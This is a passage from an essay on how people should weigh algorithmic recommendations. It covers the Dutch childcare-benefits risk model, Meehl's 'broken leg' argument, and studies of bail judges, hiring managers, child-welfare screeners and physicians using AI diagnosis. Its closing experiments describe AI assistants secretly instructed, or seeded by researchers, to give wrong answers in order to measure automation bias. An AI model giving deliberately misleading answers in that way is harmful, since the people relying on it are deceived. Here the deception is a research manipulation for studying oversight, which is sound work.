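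An official who can't see a score of 0.95 isn't influenced by it and can judge the application more independently. But an official who doesn't know why they were sent the application also can't notice if the reason is a bad one. One way to get both benefits would be to reveal the score and its grounds only after the official has recorded an initial judgment.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp describe an official who decides whether to treat an applicant as a possible fraudster. In the government's account, the model estimated whether an application contained errors, and the official checked the application against the legal requirements. People inside the tax authority seem to have confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), an official study of the manual checks, quotes a parliamentary inquiry that criticised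 the use of the model for this confusion. The system could easily have provided an undercutting defeater by displaying the line "This selection is not evidence of fraud" on the screen.

#### Nationality

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp write that the algorithm misclassified many people with dual nationality. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens examined the algorithm's scoring sheets and found that it never used dual nationality. The only nationality information it used was whether an applicant was Dutch, and someone with a Dutch and a Moroccan passport counted as Dutch. The authority still judged this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that Toeslagen had unlawfully kept records of Dutch applicants' other nationalities.

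The authors propose warning officials whenever Bulgarian nationality had weighed heavily in a score. Bulgarian criminals had brought people to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names, but by then had moved on to other methods. The warning would never have appeared, because the model didn't distinguish Bulgarians from other foreigners.

Confirmation of lawful residence would have been a better defeater, because a foreign applicant's legal right to benefits depends on it. For an EU citizen, lawful residence means being registered with a Dutch municipality. The authority found that the model included neither lawful residence nor municipal registration. If the screen had shown "Lawful residence confirmed", an official would have known that the most obvious legal concern about a foreign applicant didn't apply. This would have been only a partial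 defeater, because the applicant might still have reported the wrong number of childcare hours.

The paper also proposes that the system test whether changing an applicant's nationality would reverse the result. A later letter by the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) suggests that it often would not have. Selected applicants scored high on many characteristics, so changing one would probably have left them in the highest risk group. If the cut-off was 0.80, for instance, an applicant who scored 0.90 as a foreigner and 0.86 as a Dutch citizen would have been selected either way. The official would have seen no warning, although nationality had raised the score.

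Buijsman and Veluwenkamp would also allow small changes to other characteristics, which would catch more of these cases. Changing only the nationality field would leave a substitute for it in the model, the age of an applicant's citizen service number, which Toeslagen had included to estimate how long someone had lived in the country. The 2022 analysis found the problem by comparing groups, which showed that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented among those selected. Group figures can mislead too, since people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and have more to get wrong, but they reveal a pattern that an official looking at one file can't see.

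#### Distance and addresses

For another proposed defeater, the authors had to guess how the model worked. They supposed that fraudsters had named childcare providers close to home, and that the model therefore treated a short distance as suspicious. If fraudsters then began naming distant providers, a short distance would become a sign of honesty, and the screen could display it as a rebutting defeater. They say they could not verify this. According to the Staatssecretaris van Financiën, a long distance raised the score. The model would then already have counted a short distance in the applicant's favour, and an official who saw the proposed message would have counted it again.

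Buijsman and Veluwenkamp explain that the tax authority had not published all the model's indicators. Their mistake supports part of their argument, because outsiders cannot design good defeaters for a model that an organisation keeps secret.

They also suggest telling the official when an applicant has been registered at the stated address and paid taxes for several years, because the Bulgarian scheme relied on false registrations. They recognise that officials might then approve every application with a genuine address. The message is also useful only if the model hasn't already weighed the same facts. Years of registration and tax payments would be good evidence against that kind of fraud, but a long-term resident can still make a mistake about childcare costs.

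#### When the correct answers are wrong

Toeslagen used its officials' decisions on selected applications as new training examples, and some of those decisions were wrong. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën acknowledged that Toeslagen had wrongly reduced benefits when applicants sent no documents or when it failed to properly record the documents they sent. A correct application could therefore have entered the training data as an incorrect one and taught the model to select more applications like it.

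This is a problem for several of the proposed defeaters. A confidence figure calculated from the same examples would be high where officials had made the same mistake repeatedly. A log of the model's past errors would also miss these mistakes. Toeslagen did sometimes review randomly chosen applications, but this would have helped only if someone had judged them by a better standard.

*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* reports that the model selected nearly 93,000 applications and that officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60–70% of them. This rate does not by itself show that the model was accurate, because until the end of 2019 officials applied the rules so strictly that a small error could cost a parent the whole benefit.

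For the same study, staff compared 1,200 of these applications with 1,200 selected by other checks and found no sign that officials had handled the model's selections more harshly. If officials did treat them alike, perhaps strict rules did more harm than deference to the algorithm, and better on-screen warnings would have helped less than Buijsman and Veluwenkamp hope. But the researchers chose fixed numbers of applications with each outcome, so they could not compare how often officials reduced a benefit. The comparison groups also carried a high-risk label, one because of the size of the benefit and the other because an earlier official had asked for extra checks, so officials may have been as suspicious of them as of the model's selections.

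The one clear difference was that officials attached a special-treatment mark to 233 of the 600 childcare applicants the model had selected, compared with 186 of the 600 in the other group. The mark sent all of a person's later applications to manual review. Toeslagen has since deleted all such marks that were more than a year old. The risk scores were also used more widely than intended. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën reported that teams investigating abuse and terrorist financing had used them. An official in another team would be even less likely to know what a score meant, so any warning about a score has to accompany it.

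### What defeaters cost

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp admit that more information could make decisions worse, because officials may struggle to combine it. They would therefore show most warnings only for applications the system has marked as suspicious. Experiments can test whether users act on warnings. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) cites several in which explanations did not reliably align users' trust with a system's accuracy.

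Warnings also take time to review, and someone has to decide how strong a defeater must be before the system shows it. The authors don't specify this threshold, but say it probably varies with the stakes. Suppose, for example, that a system marks 1,000 applications as suspicious, 300 of them wrongly, and an official needs half an hour to review each one that carries a warning.

| When the system shows a warning | Wrongly marked applications with a warning | Correctly marked applications with a warning | Hours of review |
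|---|---|---|---|
| Only for strong defeaters | 180 | 140 | 160 |
| For weak defeaters too | 270 | 420 | 345 |
| Always | 300 | 700 | 500 |

Including weak defeaters catches 90 more mistakes and takes 185 more hours, or about two hours per mistake. Catching the last 30 takes another 155 hours, or about five hours each. Two hours is worth spending to prevent a family from losing its childcare benefit, but not to prevent an unnecessary reminder letter. An official who has to review everything may also start to rush, and would then catch fewer mistakes than the last row shows.

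The absence of a warning is also informative. If the system warns only about strong defeaters, 120 of the 680 applications without a warning are wrongly marked, or about 18%, compared with 30% overall. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp mention a proposal to tell users when a system has looked for defeaters and found none. This could save time, but the message would cover only the problems that the designers thought of. In the Dutch case, "No sign of bias" could have meant only that changing the nationality field made no difference.

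The problem is harder when the user has only undercutting defeaters. An official who learns that the model is unreliable for self-employed parents still has no reason to approve a self-employed parent's application. The paper suggests sending some doubtful cases for further human review, but applicants then have to wait. At Toeslagen, the review could last several months. New applicants got no money during that time, and people who already received a benefit kept the old amount but had to wait for any increase. A warning that only prolonged the review would have harmed the people it was meant to protect.

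The designers therefore need to decide what happens when the system's output is disregarded. One option is to treat the application as if the model had never selected it, and pay the benefit unless an official finds a specific error. Some families would have to repay large sums later, which was one of the outcomes the model was supposed to prevent. Petrov had no such option, since he had to report something before the radar could settle the matter.

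Finally, the warnings come from other programs and databases, which can also be wrong. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp accept that their proposal makes users less dependent on the main algorithm but leaves them dependent on the system as a whole. This is still an improvement if the parts tend to fail in different cases, as with the video and its soundtrack.

### What appeals by affected people add

People affected by a decision often know things that no designer thought to include. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp would let applicants submit such information as rebutting defeaters, such as a letter from the childcare provider. They would also tell applicants which facts mattered most, so that applicants know what to send. A parent told only that her application is under review would have to guess, but if she learns that the problem is the distance to the nursery, she can explain that it is next to her office.

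Appeals did reveal mistakes in the Dutch case. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* examined 600 childcare applications that the model had selected. In 67 of them, the applicant had objected or asked for a revision, and 46 succeeded. Because of how the sample was chosen, these figures don't give a success rate for all applicants. People with strong cases may also be more likely to object, so the figures don't show that two-thirds of all the decisions were mistaken.

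Few people used this route. The nearly 93,000 selected applications led to about 3,700 formal objections, or 4%. Some of the other applicants must have disagreed with the decision too, but objecting takes time, confidence and some understanding of what went wrong. Of 100 childcare applicants in the sample whose benefit had been stopped, 92 had received a letter asking for documents. Eighty-eight of them replied incompletely or not at all, and officials sent a reminder to only six of those 88.

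A missing reply is weak evidence that an application is incorrect. If 60% of people with incorrect applications fail to reply fully, and 40% of people with correct ones do too, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. The law required officials to send a reminder and wait before stopping a benefit, but in some of Toeslagen's procedures they stopped it when they sent the reminder. The crew of the Vincennes also got no reply to the several radio warnings they broadcast to Flight 655, but a pilot who didn't realise that the warnings were for him would have been silent too.

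Successful appeals can also help later applicants, if someone records why they succeeded. If parents with a certain type of childcare contract keep winning appeals, officials could see a warning on the screen the next time the model selects such a parent. But people rarely appeal against decisions in their favour, so these records would contain almost none of the incorrect applications that the model missed. To find those, officials would have to check some low-scoring applications at random.

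## The view that overrides should be rare, and the field evidence on it

The psychologists Paul Meehl and Robyn Dawes thought that experts who are allowed to override a good statistical rule do so too often, and would usually have done better by following it. This view has a long history in psychology, and it gives reason to doubt that users will make better decisions once they have a defeater, as the case for adding warnings assumes. If it is right, some users will lack defeaters and many others will think they have one when they don't.

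### Formulas and experts

In a 1954 book, Meehl compared clinical and statistical prediction of what a person will do. In clinical prediction, an expert reaches a judgment from the evidence, while in statistical prediction a fixed formula combines it. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, he moved this comparison to the centre of applied psychology.

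By 1954, about 20 studies had compared a formula with experts, and the formula did at least as well in every one. Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface in which Meehl counts 136 studies and says the experts did better in at most 5% of them.

*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) begins with parole in Pennsylvania, where a recommendation from prison staff went to a case analyst and then to an interviewer. A formula might add up a few facts from the file, such as the number of past convictions. It would always give the same answer to the same facts, whereas an interviewer may give more weight to an old conviction on Monday than on Friday. This inconsistency lowers accuracy even if the interviewer is right on average about how much convictions matter. Dawes argued in 1979 that even a formula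 that weights every relevant fact equally often predicts better than an expert.

Meehl's question was about how to combine evidence, not how to gather it. In one early comparison, the equation's inputs were vague impressions of the kind that psychiatric staff formed in their daily work, and the equation still did much better than the staff. So experts may notice useful things even if they are poor at combining them into a conclusion.

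### The broken leg

Meehl thought that people should sometimes override the formula. He imagined a formula that uses facts such as a professor's age and academic subject to predict a 90% chance that the professor will go to the cinema tonight. If someone then learns that the professor has just broken a leg, nobody sensible would stick with the formula.

A 90% chance that the professor will go to the cinema means odds of 9 to 1. A new fact makes staying home more likely than going out only if the fact is more than nine times as probable when the professor stays home. A freshly broken leg easily meets this condition. Suppose instead that a friend says the professor looked tired, and that the professor looks tired twice as often on evenings spent at home. The odds fall only to 9 to 2, or an 82% chance of going.

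The broken leg is a good reason to override the formula because nobody disputes that the leg is broken or that a broken leg would keep someone from going out for the evening. It is also rare, so the people who built the formula would have had few professors with broken legs in their data and could not easily have included it.

Real cases seldom contain anything as clear as a broken leg, but people often think they do. Suppose a formula is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and ten of its 100 mistakes involve a real broken leg. An expert spots all ten but also sees one in 50 of the other 990 cases, where the fact they noticed has no bearing on the outcome. The formula is right on about 45 of those 50. By overriding it in all 60 cases, the expert corrects 15 mistakes and makes 45 new ones, so the number of correct answers falls from 900 to 870. Overriding would lower the total whenever the expert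 saw more than about 12 false broken legs alongside the ten real ones.

False defeaters are easy to find. Nobody is typical in every respect, so anyone who knows a case in detail will notice something unusual about it and can usually think of a reason it should matter. Experience may not correct the habit of overriding for such reasons, because experts, like the recruiters who use HireVue, often don't learn how the other decision would have turned out.

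### Missing outcomes and the bail study

Researchers who study overrides have the same problem. If a judge detains someone whom a risk tool would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. Researchers can't simply leave the detained defendants out either, because the judges were trying to detain the riskier ones.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) worked around this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States between October 2016 and March 2020. A risk tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detaining anyone who scored 6 for new arrest, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of its recommendations to detain and 12% of its recommendations to release,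 or 18% overall. By these figures, more than half of the overrides detained someone the tool had recommended releasing, and in those cases there was no outcome to check.

The solution relies on the court having assigned defendants arrested at the same time and place to judges almost at random. The judges therefore saw similar defendants, but some released just over 70% of them and others more than 95%. The more defendants a judge releases, the fewer outcomes are missing. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among the people released, and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that 14.7% of all defendants, including those who were jailed, would have missed court or been arrested again if released.

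They repeated this for defendants below various risk scores, which gave the misconduct rate that the tool would have produced at different release rates. Then they calculated, for each judge j,

ΔM = M_j − M_s(j)

Here M_j is the misconduct rate among the defendants whom the judge released, and M_s(j) is the estimated rate if the tool had released the same share, starting with the lowest scores. A positive result means the judge did worse than the tool. The comparison keeps the release rate fixed because a judge may override the tool to release more people, which isn't a mistake about who is risky. For example, the tool recommended releasing just over 80% of defendants, whose estimated misconduct rate was 13.8%. A judge who released the same share and had a misconduct rate of 17% would score 3.2 percentage points.

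The average score was 2.4 points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and Angelova and colleagues report the same figure in the *Review of Economic Studies* version. An estimated 69% (standard error 14 points) did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. The misconduct rate among the defendants the judges released was 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% expected if they had released everyone. Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total, at about 15 of every 100 defendants instead of 13, because more people would have been free.

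The 90% depends on how the researchers filled in the missing outcomes. If they had assumed that every detained defendant would have behaved well, 98% of the judges would have looked worse than the tool, but none would have if they had assumed that every one would have misbehaved. A more cautious version of the method, which extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allows for either extreme beyond that, still puts at least 87% of the judges below the tool. The result also holds for violent rearrests alone, so the judges were not simply accepting more missed court dates to protect public safety.

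However, these judges had little chance to find a broken leg, because they usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing itself lasted under five minutes, and the prosecutor almost never attended. The study is strong evidence against frequent overrides by people who have much the same information as the tool, but weaker evidence against overrides by a doctor who has spent an hour with a patient.

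### Managers who overrule a hiring test

As with detained defendants, the data don't show how rejected job applicants would have done. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising, and managers could still hire whom they liked. The typical worker left after 99 days, so the firms cared a lot about how long people stayed. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

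Hoffman and colleagues then asked whether managers who often overruled the test hired better people than managers who seldom did. For each person hired, they counted one exception for every better-rated applicant left unhired, then divided the total by the largest number possible. Suppose five greens and five yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow was hired over the four remaining greens, which makes four exceptions. Hiring two yellows would have made ten, so the exception rate is 40%. The real data covered 445 managers and 91,000 hires after testing began, and the average rate was 22%.

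Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed about 6% less time, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have hired people who stayed longer. In the six firms that recorded output per hour, there was no sign that managers who made more exceptions had chosen workers who were more productive but more likely to leave.

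Managers weren't assigned to make more or fewer exceptions, so something else could explain the pattern. Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all took other jobs would seem to have overruled the test. They got similar results using only groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error is less likely.

They also recovered some of the missing outcomes, because managers sometimes passed over an applicant one month and hired the same person later. Greens who had been passed over for a red stayed roughly 14% longer than the red did, and yellows roughly 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed only about 4% longer, and that estimate is imprecise. The later hires may have been the best of those whom managers had passed over. So the evidence is fairly good that hiring a red over a green was usually a mistake, but it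 is unclear whether hiring a yellow over a green did much harm.

The study compares managers who made more exceptions with managers who made fewer, so it does not show that managers should never make them. A firm that banned exceptions would lose the good ones too. Hoffman and colleagues add that a manager's private impressions may be more useful in jobs that involve skilled work or teamwork.

### When the tool has a fault

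The bail tool and the hiring test were both working as their designers intended, but a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, was not. Call workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. From August 2016, the tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report, based on public records. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home reached 18, the screen marked the report for mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

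The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros instead of the true values, which made the tool display wrong scores, though most were only slightly off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with what the workers did.

Workers chose to investigate 66% of the reports that the screen marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. They did better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. When the correct score would have made investigation mandatory, they investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

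The corrected score helps with the missing outcomes because it exists for every report, including those that nobody investigated. But it is only what the tool would have displayed if it had worked, so agreement with it doesn't prove that a child was in danger. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore also checked what social workers found when they visited, although this was possible only for the families they did visit. In the 11 to 15 band, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

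The workers may not have noticed that the scores were wrong. If they had ignored the tool and relied on the phone call and the records, their decisions would still have matched the correct score better than the faulty one. They didn't ignore it entirely, since after the tool arrived they investigated 71% of the reports that deserved a mandatory mark, up from 58% before. But the study may be as much evidence for the value of keeping a second source of information as for people's skill at spotting errors.

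That second source was unusually good. The workers could see the correct values in the records that the tool drew on, and they had learned to do the job before the tool existed. This is also why the case differs from Meehl's. The decisive fact was an ordinary input that the tool had received as a zero, rather than a rare event that the designers had left out.

A newer study of child protection measures outcomes better because it uses hospital records, which include injured children whether or not anyone investigated their families. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in which some child-protection workers had an algorithm's support when choosing which cases to investigate. The paper's February 2026 version reports that access to the algorithm cut hospital admissions for child injuries by 21% and also reduced the agency's surveillance of Black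 children. The trial compared workers with and without the algorithm, so it supports giving people such tools but doesn't show whether their overrides improved on the algorithm's advice.

### Whose overrides help

About 10% of the bail judges did better than the tool. Luck alone doesn't explain this, because a judge's performance in the first half of the period predicted performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others and used the information it had, such as past arrests, in much the same way.

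The judges differed mainly in how they used information the tool lacked. The weaker ones gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state, and too little to the aggravating factors that court staff had flagged. When Angelova and colleagues asked the judges what mattered to them in setting money bail, the better ones put more emphasis on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could pay, while the weaker ones emphasized demographic factors more, including race.

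The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the case before them. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, reports that after these judges heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by about 12 percentage points over the next two work periods. The better judges' rate hardly changed after such cases. For the weaker judges, a shocking case made unrelated defendants look more dangerous, which is a false broken leg of the kind Meehl's followers worry about.

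A court would struggle to pick out the better judges in advance. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no detectable difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but many judges without that background were in the weaker group too. Even with more than three years of cases, the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show reliably which group each one belongs to.

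People may also follow or override a tool for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright thinks a recommendation may reduce the blame a judge bears for a mistake. If so, a judge who has found a broken leg may still follow the tool to avoid bearing all the blame for a wrong override.

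### When the AI is much more accurate than the user

The formulas Meehl studied were often only a little better than the experts. The more accurate the system is compared with its user, the stronger the case for rare overrides, and in medicine the gap can now be large. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the possible diagnoses.

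Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% on these cases with textbooks and internet searches and 22% without, according to 박 (2026) in the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%. The Chinese news report *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (IT之家, 2026) adds that MAI-DxO did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which are older than GPT-6 Astra.

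The table applies these percentages to 1,000 cases of each kind, on the assumption that the AI and the physician make mistakes independently.

| Cases | AI right | Physician right | Only the AI right | Only the physician right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 800 | 470 | 424 | 94 |
| Very hard, with references | 830 | 360 | 531 | 61 |
| Very hard, without references | 830 | 220 | 647 | 37 |

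In the emergency cases where only one of the two is right, it is the AI about 4.5 times as often as the physician. To justify keeping their own diagnosis, a physician therefore needs a reason that occurs more than 4.5 times as often when they are right as when the AI is right. On the very hard cases, the figure is nearly 9 with references and about 17 without. A vague sense that something is off will rarely be strong enough evidence.

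Physicians' mistakes and the AI's are unlikely to be independent, but however they overlap, a physician who overrode the AI at every disagreement would end up with 330 fewer correct diagnoses per 1,000 cases than one who never did. Even if physicians were right in all 200 emergency cases that the AI got wrong, the AI would still be right and the physicians wrong in 530 others.

But the physicians in the study were generalists, and a hospital would normally send the hardest cases to specialists or a team. A specialist who is right 75% of the time on cases where the AI is right 83% of the time needs much less evidence to justify an override. If their mistakes are independent, only the AI would be right in 208 of 1,000 such cases and only the specialist in 128, a ratio of about 1.6.

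Simulated cases also leave out most broken legs. The physician and the AI can learn only what the simulation provides, so the physician can't notice that a patient winces on the stairs or looks at her husband before answering. Published cases are usually chosen because they are instructive and have a known answer, while some real patients go home without a firm diagnosis. A correct diagnosis is also only one step towards making the patient better, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes.

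Doctors may not outperform AI even when the patients are real. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes an earlier *Science* study that included actual cases from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. An OpenAI model gave diagnoses at three points between a patient's arrival and admission to hospital, and it matched and often outperformed the doctors. But the hospital had already treated these patients, so the model worked from what staff had chosen to write down. Microsoft has arranged to test MAI-DxO on patients at the same hospital, which should better show how often doctors have important information that the system lacks.

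### Whether an average can settle an unusual case

The obvious objection is that we can't be certain about a particular patient from an average. The psychologist Gordon Allport, whom Meehl quotes, made a similar objection to statistical prediction. Even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, Allport thought it a fallacy to conclude that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending, because that person has a life of their own and will either reoffend or not.

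Allport's objection goes too far. A judge who knows only that the delinquent comes from a broken home still has to decide what to expect, and 80% is the best available figure. Knowing that the person will either reoffend or not doesn't help, because the judge doesn't know which. But further facts can make the 80% irrelevant, just as knowing that a scan came from the portable machine made the system's overall 95% irrelevant. Similarly, the broken leg puts the professor in a much narrower group, people who broke a leg today, whose evening plans are easy to predict.

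Defenders of rare overrides can accept this, but they reject the inference that the system is probably wrong about a case because the case is unusual. A doctor who says that a patient is taking a drug known to distort the blood test has identified a narrower group of patients and knows how the system will do on them. The doctor doesn't know this if all she can say is that the patient isn't like the others, since the system may do just as well on unusual patients, or she may do even worse on them than the system does.

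The reply also applies to the evidence against overriding. The finding that 90% of bail judges did worse than a tool doesn't prove that any particular override was a mistake, or that a particular judge is in the 90%. But a judge who claims to be an exception is making a prediction about themselves, and most judges who made it would be wrong. To justify that prediction, they would need better evidence than their own confidence, such as a record of past overrides that turned out well, which can't exist for overrides that left someone in jail.

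The strongest evidence against keeping overrides rare is the fault in Allegheny County. Real broken-leg cases are rare while a system works as it did in testing. But when its inputs fail, it can get hundreds of cases wrong in the same week, and workers who have learned to override only once or twice a year may follow it in all of them. The right number of overrides therefore depends on whether the system is still working, and a sudden rise in overrides may be the first sign that it isn't.

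## Can users tell a wrong recommendation from a right one?

A hospital's staff could override an AI system as often as it makes mistakes and still override it in the wrong cases. Psychologists study such problems with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to say yes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people who oversee AI systems.

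### Discrimination ability and response bias

A user might follow 90% of an AI system's correct recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, call the first figure the hit rate, H, and the second the false alarm rate, F. Neither rate alone shows how well the user can tell right recommendations from wrong ones, since a user who follows every recommendation has a perfect hit rate but catches no mistakes.

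The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the user an impression of how right it seems. Correct recommendations seem more right on average, but the impressions overlap, and the user follows any recommendation that seems right enough. If the impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for correct recommendations and one for wrong ones, then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

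Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For this user, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(60%) is 0.25, so d' is about 1.0 and c is about −0.8.

Discrimination ability, d', is the distance between the two curves. It is 0 for someone who follows correct and wrong recommendations equally often. Response bias, c, measures how right a recommendation must seem before the user follows it. It is negative for users who tend to accept advice and positive for those who tend to reject it. The user in the worked example who reads 80% of scans correctly might follow the AI only when its output matches their own reading. They would then follow 80% of its correct outputs and 20% of its wrong ones, so d' would be about 1.7 and c would be 0.

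If the user with a d' of 1.0 reads alarming news about AI and becomes more suspicious of every recommendation, c rises but d' stays the same. The table shows the effect on 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are correct.

| Attitude | c | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Mistakes rejected (of 50) | Correct advice rejected (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | −0.8 | 90% | 60% | 20 | 95 |
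| Neutral | 0 | 70% | 30% | 35 | 288 |
| Suspicious | +0.8 | 40% | 10% | 45 | 570 |

A user who moves from trusting to neutral rejects 15 more mistakes but also 193 more correct recommendations. If d' rose to 2 instead, the user could still follow 90% of the correct advice while rejecting 38 of the 50 mistakes. Recognising defeaters should raise d', because a defeater gives the user a reason to doubt particular recommendations without casting doubt on the others.

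A negative c isn't necessarily a fault. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. If following a wrong recommendation is k times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the best value is

c = (1/d') × ln [k × p(wrong) / p(correct)]

If a system is right 95% of the time and the user has a d' of 1.0, this gives about −2.9 when both mistakes are equally bad, so the user should follow almost every recommendation. The trusting user's −0.8 is right only if following a wrong recommendation is eight to nine times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

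### Automation bias in pilots and doctors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite available signs that it is wrong. In 1992, Mosier and colleagues simulated an engine fire for pilots in a flight simulator. An automated checklist instructed them to shut down the other engine. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), 75% of the pilots did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

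The 25% shows that some pilots would have shut down the wrong engine anyway. The 75% is only a false alarm rate. Without knowing how often the same pilots followed correct automated advice, we can't tell whether they were poor at spotting errors or ready to accept any recommendation from the checklist.

Mosier and colleagues later distinguished errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong prompt, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because no prompt appeared. A pilot using autopilot may miss a drift in altitude because no alarm sounds, even though the altimeter shows it. Similarly, a radiologist could miss a tumour that the AI hasn't marked.

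*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known medical experiment on this question, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps include the help from right suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones, so wrong suggestions probably lowered accuracy by less than the full gap.

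*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a trial in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and their top diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%.

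Only half of the cases contained errors, so the damage in those cases was larger than the averages suggest. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the physicians with flawed advice still got about 62% of the altered ones right. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some of these physicians hadn't read the advice. The study also had no group without AI, so some of the difference between the groups may be due to accurate advice helping the other physicians.

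*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Physicians who also saw a warning signal for each case scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not. This suggests that some physicians without the signal could have rejected a wrong recommendation if prompted to re-examine it. In both trials the researchers chose the errors, and mistakes a current model makes on its own may be harder to notice.

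### No judgment formed beforehand

A user who has no opinion has nothing to compare the AI's answer with. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents this work as evidence for a third mode of thinking alongside intuition and deliberation, but the experimental results matter whether or not that theory is right.

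The questions came from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind easily and a little thought reveals the right one. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven questions of this type, and about two-thirds of the participants could consult an AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others.

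Participants without the assistant were right 45.8% of the time. Those with it were right on 71.0% of the questions where it was correct and 31.5% of those where it was wrong. They opened it for just over half of the questions, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Their sensitivity to whether it was correct (d') was about 0.6, and their bias toward following it (c) was about −1.1. Some of those who followed a wrong answer would have given it anyway, because it was the first to come to mind. But the fall from 45.8% to 31.5% shows that others got questions wrong that they could have answered correctly.

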